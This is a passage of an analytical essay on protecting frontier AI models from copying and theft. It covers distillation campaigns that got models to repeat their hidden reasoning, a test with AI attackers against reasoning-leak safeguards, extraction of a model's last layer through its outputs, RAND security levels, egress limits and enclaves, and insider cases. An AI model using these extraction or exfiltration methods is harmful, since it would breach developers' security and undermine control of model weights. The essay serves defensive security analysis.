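Most of the evidence comes from the accusers, who have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites their campaigns as a reason to keep restricting China's access to chips. It also holds the account records, so outsiders can't easily check its claims. In August a group of European researchers tried a different approach. They gave several open models the opening words of reasoning that they had extracted from American ones, and Kimi K3 continued in strikingly similar ways. A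 DeepSeek model did not show this similarity to Claude's reasoning. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*

### The reasoning that customers don't see

A model's reasoning includes the approaches it abandoned and the mistakes it corrected, so a student model can learn more from it than from a finished answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, therefore shows customers only summaries. But its service also sends them the full reasoning in encrypted form, and their software returns it with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

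In July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI's models 16,000 requests to turn this hidden text back into readable text, mostly over two days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't say how often the requests had worked. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that nobody broke the encryption. But the operators didn't need to break it, because the models could read the hidden text and the operators only had to get the models to repeat it.

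OpenAI also studied how much a copier gains from a model's exact reasoning, and published the results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Its researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student model. One learned from a teacher model's exact reasoning in programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and the other from what a customer normally sees, including the final answers, the summaries and the teacher's use of software tools.

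After a first round of training on these examples, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better. The researchers then gave both versions some reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact reasoning then helped only at the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other version did better with less. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports that the advantage lasted only with larger amounts of computing. Neither account gives the size of the gain.

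OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. Its results support this, but not very strongly, since the advantage disappeared in some conditions. The less informed student also had plenty to learn from, because it used material that OpenAI sells to everyone.

### From 54.0 percent to 0.2 percent

In the same report, OpenAI described a test of its new defences in which six AI models acted as attackers and adapted their methods. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

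This is a much better test than the one the German navy gave Enigma in 1941, because OpenAI had somebody attack the system. Attacks that often worked on the old model almost always failed on the new one. But the model and its safeguards both changed, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

They also give little indication of how much a large campaign would obtain. If each of July's 16,000 requests had counted as one attack, about 8,640 would have worked at the old rate and 32 at the new one. An average can also hide one attacker's higher success rate. If five of the six had failed every time and all six had made the same number of attempts, the sixth would have succeeded 1.2 percent of the time.

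The test can't measure attacks that none of the six models tried. In August, after outside researchers had shown how to recover hidden reasoning, OpenAI added protections. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that the security company Xint found another way to recover it that same month, through a feature that compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 23 October. The November test may well have covered it, but Xint's discovery shows how a company can close one route and miss another. OpenAI also chose the attackers and counted their successes. A low success rate would be more convincing if an outside team had tried hard to raise it and been free to publish the result.

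Hiding the reasoning also has drawbacks for customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, complains that they pay for text they can't read. He argues that the reasoning often gives the first sign that a model working on its own is going wrong, so a customer who can't see it may not stop the model in time. A summary helps only if it includes that sign.

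### Getting at the weights through questions

Under some conditions, a customer can learn some of a model's weights from its outputs. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each with its own weights. The last layer turns a list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every token the model could write next, and there may be 50,000 or more tokens. Because the scores come from a much shorter list, they can't vary independently. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and recover the layer's weights, though not uniquely, because different combinations of weights and lists can produce the same scores, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both equal 12.

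In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this to two small, old OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than 20 dollars. OpenAI then restricted the score information its service gave customers.

This was an impressive result, but the last layer is a small part of a large model. GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, used a list of 12,288 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its last layer had about 618 million of the model's 175 billion weights, or 0.35 percent. The method doesn't extend directly to the deeper layers, because their calculations are more complicated and the customer never sees the results.

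The extraction campaigns that OpenAI, Anthropic and the American agencies described in 2026 sought models' answers and reasoning rather than their weights. This is weak evidence that recovering a whole frontier model by querying it remains impractical. The evidence is weak because distillation may be cheaper, and because a state that had found a way to get the weights would have good reason to keep it secret, as the NSA apparently did with differential cryptanalysis.

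### Checking customers and spoiling the answers

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but the copiers of early 2026 got access through resellers. The agencies want companies to verify identities more strictly. Stricter checks reduce revenue, because some honest customers will give up or go to a competitor with a shorter sign-up form. The checks also don't stop a copier who pays someone to open an account with genuine identity documents.

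Companies can also watch for suspicious patterns. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its newer safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A 99 percent cut in the 16 million exchanges of February's report would still leave 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. Anonymous sources also claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by moving to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, Anthropic protected itself partly by shifting the copying to a competitor, and the Chinese companies may have lost little.

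MeriTalk reports that the agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A company could vary the style of the answers, leave out some of the reasoning, or switch customers to a weaker model without telling them. A copier who was openly refused would open another account, but one who doesn't notice the change may spend months training on poor data.

Honest customers who received altered answers wouldn't notice either. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them copiers, and a detector that catches 95 percent of the copiers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. All these figures except the 24,000 are invented. The detector would flag 22,800 copiers and 99,760 honest customers, so about four in five of those who received altered answers would be honest. A business that relied on the answers could make expensive mistakes. Once the practice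 became known, other customers would have to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate, much as Crypto AG's customers eventually had to wonder about their cipher machines.

The agencies also suggested adding random noise to answers, which makes copying harder but can make a model less accurate for everyone. A company would lose fewer customers if it seriously altered answers only for confirmed copiers, but by the time it confirms a copier, he may already have much of the data he wanted.

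### Selling to fewer people

A rival can't train a copy on answers it never receives, so the most reliable protection is to sell the strongest model to only a few customers. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It broadly released a version for defensive cybersecurity tasks but restricted access to the more dangerous abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fortune (2026) attributes the restriction to fear of hacking, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. Any protection against copying was a side effect, and it may be incomplete. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many of another model's harmless programming answers might learn skills also useful for attacks.

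Restricted release is also likely to be the most expensive defence. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and stays competitive for a year, and an ordinary customer brings in $100 in that time after running costs. The company needs 20 million such customers to break even. If it sells to only 1,000 approved organisations, each has to contribute $2 million. Some banks and governments might pay that, but a small hospital that needs help finding flaws in its software could not.

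The British could restrict Ultra to a few officers on their own side because they didn't need it to make money. An AI company sells access to strangers, so someone who wants to copy its model can become a customer by subscribing or buying from a reseller.

A company selling access to a model also has no real equivalent of Ultra's cover stories. The Allies could use a reconnaissance flight to hide where their information came from, but someone copying a model from its answers wants the answers themselves and already knows which model produced them.

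An AI company is better off than Bletchley Park was in one respect. The Allies could have lost their whole source if a single message had convinced the Germans that their cipher was broken. Anyone copying a model needs a great many of its answers, so a company can lose some without losing most of its lead. The comparison with Ultra works fairly well for the weights, because the Germans couldn't learn how a bombe worked by watching their ships sink, and a customer learns next to nothing about the weights from a model's answers.

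## Whether model weights can meet the same conditions

Customers can't work out a frontier model's weights from its answers, so a state that wants the weights has to steal the file. Someone might hope that a company could prevent this, because the Allies kept Ultra from Germany and Lockheed apparently kept the F-117's shape from the Soviet Union. That hope rests on three premises:

1. Some technical secrets stayed safe from capable states that were looking for them.
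2. Certain conditions kept those secrets safe.
3. Model weights meet those conditions, or something else can do the same job.

The first premise needs only one good case, and Ultra is one. The second is weaker, because eleven cases are too few to show whether the conditions or luck protected the secrets. The third is mostly about computers and AI companies. If the third is false, weights might still be safe for some new reason, but Ultra and the F-117 would give us no reason to expect that.

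### The eight conditions, applied to a file

A company can't split a model's weights among its staff as Groves split blueprints, but hardly any of the staff need to read the weights. RAND (2024) points out that most uses don't require free access to the whole file. An engineer can query the model or start a training run through an interface that never hands over a copy, much as a server requests a signature from a hardware security module. Such an interface could replace compartments and might work better, since the bomb's designers had to know the secret to do their jobs.

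Model weights don't meet the condition that rivals not know what to look for, and nothing can replace that condition. The German physicists doubted that a bomb was possible, but every intelligence service today knows what weights are and which companies have the best ones.

Weights do better on disguise and meet this condition, because running the model reveals almost nothing about the numbers inside it. The model's behaviour does not meet it, since a rival can copy that behaviour by distillation.

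A thief doesn't need physical access to steal weights from a machine connected to the internet. A popular model also runs in many data centres, and an intruder has to get into only one. If each of 20 data centres had a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent. Most models today don't meet the condition, but engineers have serious plans for a substitute.

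Using stolen weights also takes little skill or industry. According to a RAND study, a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which he may be able to infer from the file. The study put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens, or about 750 million words, would cost under $5,000. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A state would need a great many chips to run a stolen model on a huge scale, and these may be hard to buy, but a shortage would only limit how much it could use the model.

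Judging whether insiders are loyal is much harder. AI companies employ civilians from many countries who often change jobs. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that an extremely high proportion of the technical staff aren't US citizens, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. Citizenship is a poor test of loyalty, though, since the spies Walker, Boyce and Hall were all born in the United States. A company can partly replace trust by requiring two people to approve anything dangerous.

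Whether weights lose their value before they get out depends on why their theft would matter. The last condition, that nobody else discovers the secret, does not hold in practice. A rival will never arrive at exactly the same weights, but it can train a different model that does the same things.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND introduced five security levels for weights in 2024, and most later work on the subject uses them. Each level describes the attackers that a company's defences should stop.

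| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | those states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an operation by the highest level of attacker to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars and techniques well ahead of anything public.

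The levels come from expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies, and asked which attackers could carry out which attacks. The interviewees sometimes disagreed strongly, and the scores are rough averages. This was a sensible way to start, but a company that did everything on the SL5 list would be relying on informed guesses that nobody outside the intelligence services could confirm.

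In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or working towards SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4. She said this was her impression and that no company had published its level. If she was right, most of them were not yet secure against a single disloyal employee, let alone a determined state.

### Twelve days or three years

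The size of model weights makes them harder to steal than most computer files. The largest models take up terabytes. An owner can use this by setting an egress limit, which caps the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

Copying out a terabyte takes about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, and a little over three years at 10 kilobytes a second. The table also gives the average transfer rate for the intruders who claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes from Boeing over three years.

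| Data leaving per second | 1 terabyte | Compressed to 250 gigabytes | A 10-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte | 12 days | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 10 kilobytes | 3.2 years | 9.5 months | 12 days |
| 700 bytes | 45 years | 11 years | 5 months |

A thief doesn't need a perfect copy of the weights and could take a compressed one. Developers often store each weight with fewer digits, which can shrink a model to a quarter of its size without making it much worse. A limit on data transfer that seems to delay theft by three years may therefore delay it by less than one.

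An egress limit works only because the weights are very large. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this, and they want other protection for any model that isn't much larger than the output it has to send. Developers may learn to fit today's best abilities into 10 gigabytes, and a thief could then get such a model out under the slower limit in 12 days.

The limit also restricts how many customers a company can serve. Suppose each customer receives 200 bytes of text a second, which is roughly 45 tokens. At 10 kilobytes a second, the company could serve 50 customers at once. A service with a million customers at once would send out 200 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in 83 minutes. An intruder who took over all of that traffic would be noticed, but one who hid stolen data in 1 percent of it would have the terabyte in about six days.

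An egress limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. It also doesn't protect copies stored elsewhere, and Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. An intruder who can't take the model out may still be able to use it in place or tamper with it.

Limiting how fast data can leave a network gives almost no protection to short secrets. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 10-kilobyte note on a new training method gets out in one second.

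### A network with no connection outside

The draft SL5 standard, dated March 2026 and published in May, combines a limit on outbound data with physical isolation. The task force behind it includes security engineers from leading AI companies, though the people acknowledged in the draft haven't necessarily endorsed it.

A company following the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network not connected to the internet. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" on that network, each occupying a single building and running only software that staff had tested and signed. Researchers outside an enclave could send in approved code or ask the model questions, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. The company could use less of that bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out. If two enclaves had to exchange more data than the limit allowed,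 someone would carry it on encrypted drives.

Shielded racks would stop outsiders from picking up stray radio signals from the computers. The most sensitive areas would have no cameras, microphones or wireless devices, and nobody would work there alone.

This would mean that spies again needed physical access, as they did for nearly all the older secrets. But it suits a company that mainly uses its best model for its own research much better than one that depends on selling answers to the public. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have the first kind of company in mind, and they expect more and more of models' value to come from internal research as AI takes over AI research. In 2025 Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a company could run its models for users at all under SL5.

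Some of the equipment isn't ready either. The weights have to be in readable form while a chip calculates with them, so someone who controls the computer around the chip might copy them. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 study, describes confidential computing as a remedy. This technique keeps data in a protected area that even the computer's operator can't read. But Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and chip makers generally don't claim that their hardware can resist physical attacks. Closing the gaps takes years, because the makers have to design the protection into the chips from the start.

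The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government. Its five grades of clearance, with interviews for the higher ones, are meant to come as close to government practice as a company can. But government vetting let Walker keep his access for years, so even matching it might not be enough.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

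### One-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes something narrower, a building that would only run finished models and leave training to other sites. This would remove many of the reasons for people to get near the weights or keep changing the software.

The design divides the computers into zones and joins them with data diodes, which are links that can carry data in only one direction. An example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder who sends a command through a diode gets no reply along it, so he can't easily tell whether his attack worked or adjust it. But the model's answers still have to leave by some route, and diodes alone can't distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights.

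That is one reason to control the messages between zones as well. In the design, engineers would prove mathematically that the rules for passing messages behave as specified. The proof would be much stronger than ordinary testing, which can only try some of the possible inputs. But it wouldn't catch a mistake in the specification or stop a technician from carrying out a drive.

Users would have to accept limited connections, software that rarely changes and little physical access. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trials, but not for ordinary commercial services. It says an owner could build such a system today from proven technology, but recommends a detailed design and a prototype as the next steps.

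Nevo, who led the 2024 study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The August design is consistent with this, because its many restrictions prevent full use of the model. Nevo would start with small government pilots that run models without training them, and expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

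Even general guidance is unfinished. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still a first draft for public comment in July. No company has publicly shown that it protects a commercial frontier model at SL5, so the case for SL5 still rests on designs that nobody has tested against a hostile state.

### A recorder behind the television

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty.

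Prosecutors later told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of these recordings contain discussion of possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Prosecutors also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer replied that he has no special or covert ties to that government, and Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

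So far, the case against the Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters isn't an espionage case. Prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

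OpenAI believes someone installed the recorder around 28 September, which would mean its staff found it within about two days. But if prosecutors are right about the dates of the recordings, someone had been recording the company for most of the month.

The charge does not concern weights, which nobody could steal this way. At two bytes each, a terabyte holds 500 billion weights, and reading them aloud at one a second would take about 16,000 years. But a meeting can easily reveal what a company plans to build or which training method has just worked.

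The arrest did not surprise some former employees. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security since before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They said the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily. The company kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. In the same report, published by The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defences against insiders and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores, and that the shared code doesn't include the weights.

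The five are anonymous, and people who lost an argument inside a company may exaggerate afterwards. But outsiders have shown that part of the complaint was justified. In July 2026, according to the security company Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an AI model made by an OpenAI rival to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the shared code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk. A state could presumably do the same. Outsiders can't check whether the weights were really out of reach.

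Companies also have commercial reasons to neglect security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that competition is too tense for AI leaders to give up speed. Nevo makes a similar argument and adds that a company suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model. OpenAI does seem to be changing its priorities. One source told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

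### Ideas that fit in a conversation

A company that kept its weights safe could still lose the ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. A company can gather its weights on a few guarded machines, but its insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The paper lists 44 ways an adversary might get them. The experts consulted for it thought that every kind of attacker, from amateurs up, could exploit human sources and careless staff.

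The older cases apply better to insights and know-how than to weights. Others can rediscover an insight, as they did with differential cryptanalysis. Some know-how is tacit, so it can leave with an engineer, as it did with Gowadia.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentation the main defence. At the top levels, this would mean isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on what researchers may say and where they may travel. Thiergart warns that extreme compartmentation would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. People on both sides know the industry well. Condon and Szilard had the same argument with Groves during the war.

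A company may reasonably guard its weights much more strictly than its ideas, because a thief with only the ideas still has to pay for the training. But the ideas can greatly reduce that cost, and secret weights are worth less if a rival can afford to train an equivalent model.

### How long the weights have to stay secret

A company that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals may not need to keep its weights secret for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 20 November it had tested its new defences on GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who stole the September model would have had OpenAI's best publicly known work for less than three months. But a rival two years behind would still gain a lot from a year-old model, so how long the weights must stay secret depends on how often the owner replaces its models and how far ahead it is.

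Cheaper training also shortens it. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that continued and computing cost the same, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost just under $10 million to match two years later and about $430,000 after five. By then most thieves with money would find it simpler to train their own. (The trend may not have continued at the same speed since 2023, and a newcomer would need to know the better methods.)

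A newer model doesn't make a stolen one less dangerous if it is misused. To prevent misuse, the weights have to stay secret until people could get the same help elsewhere, for instance from a model that anyone can download, or until defenders are ready. For hacking this might take a few years, since software companies can use the time to find and fix the flaws that the model would exploit. For biological weapons it could take much longer, because the human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed with an update as software flaws can.

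Open models may make some of this secrecy pointless, but they haven't caught up in every skill. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, did much worse than the leading American models at attacking a browser, so a thief who wanted that skill would still have had good reason to steal the American models' weights.

The longer period is much harder to achieve. If a model has a 5 percent chance of being stolen each year, it has only about a 60 percent chance of staying safe for ten years. A company worried about its lead can concentrate its security on the newest model, while one worried about misuse also has to protect its retired models or delete them. Deletion is an advantage over older secrets, because the United States could not have deleted what its engineers knew about stealth, but it does not help if somebody already has a copy.

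With an egress limit of 10 kilobytes a second, an undetected thief could take about three terabytes over ten years. Such a limit might therefore protect a commercial lead but fail to prevent misuse.

### What is known about stolen weights

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Early in 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked, after a customer's employee released a compressed copy.

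Both leaks came from people outside the company who had received the files legitimately. We know about them because the weights appeared publicly for download, but a state would have no reason to publish its copy.

None of the reported thefts from AI companies that might interest a state is known to have involved model weights. The Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. The same Indian Express article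 describes all three cases.

The lack of any public case is weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model's weights. Suppose we initially thought there was a 30 percent chance that such a theft had happened, and that a quarter of such thefts would have become public by now. The lack of a public case should then lower our estimate only to about 24 percent. If nine in ten thefts became public, it would fall to about 4 percent. These figures are invented, but the lower disclosure rate seems closer to the truth. The CIA didn't notice the loss of its hacking tools until WikiLeaks announced it, and a company that notices a theft might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

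A state could also use a stolen model for years without revealing it. It might run the model on its own closed network to search for software flaws or to help its engineers, and the owner would see only that a rival had become somewhat better at finding flaws and at engineering. Walker sold the navy's keys for about seventeen years before anyone stopped him, and companies have had weights worth a large espionage operation for only a few years.
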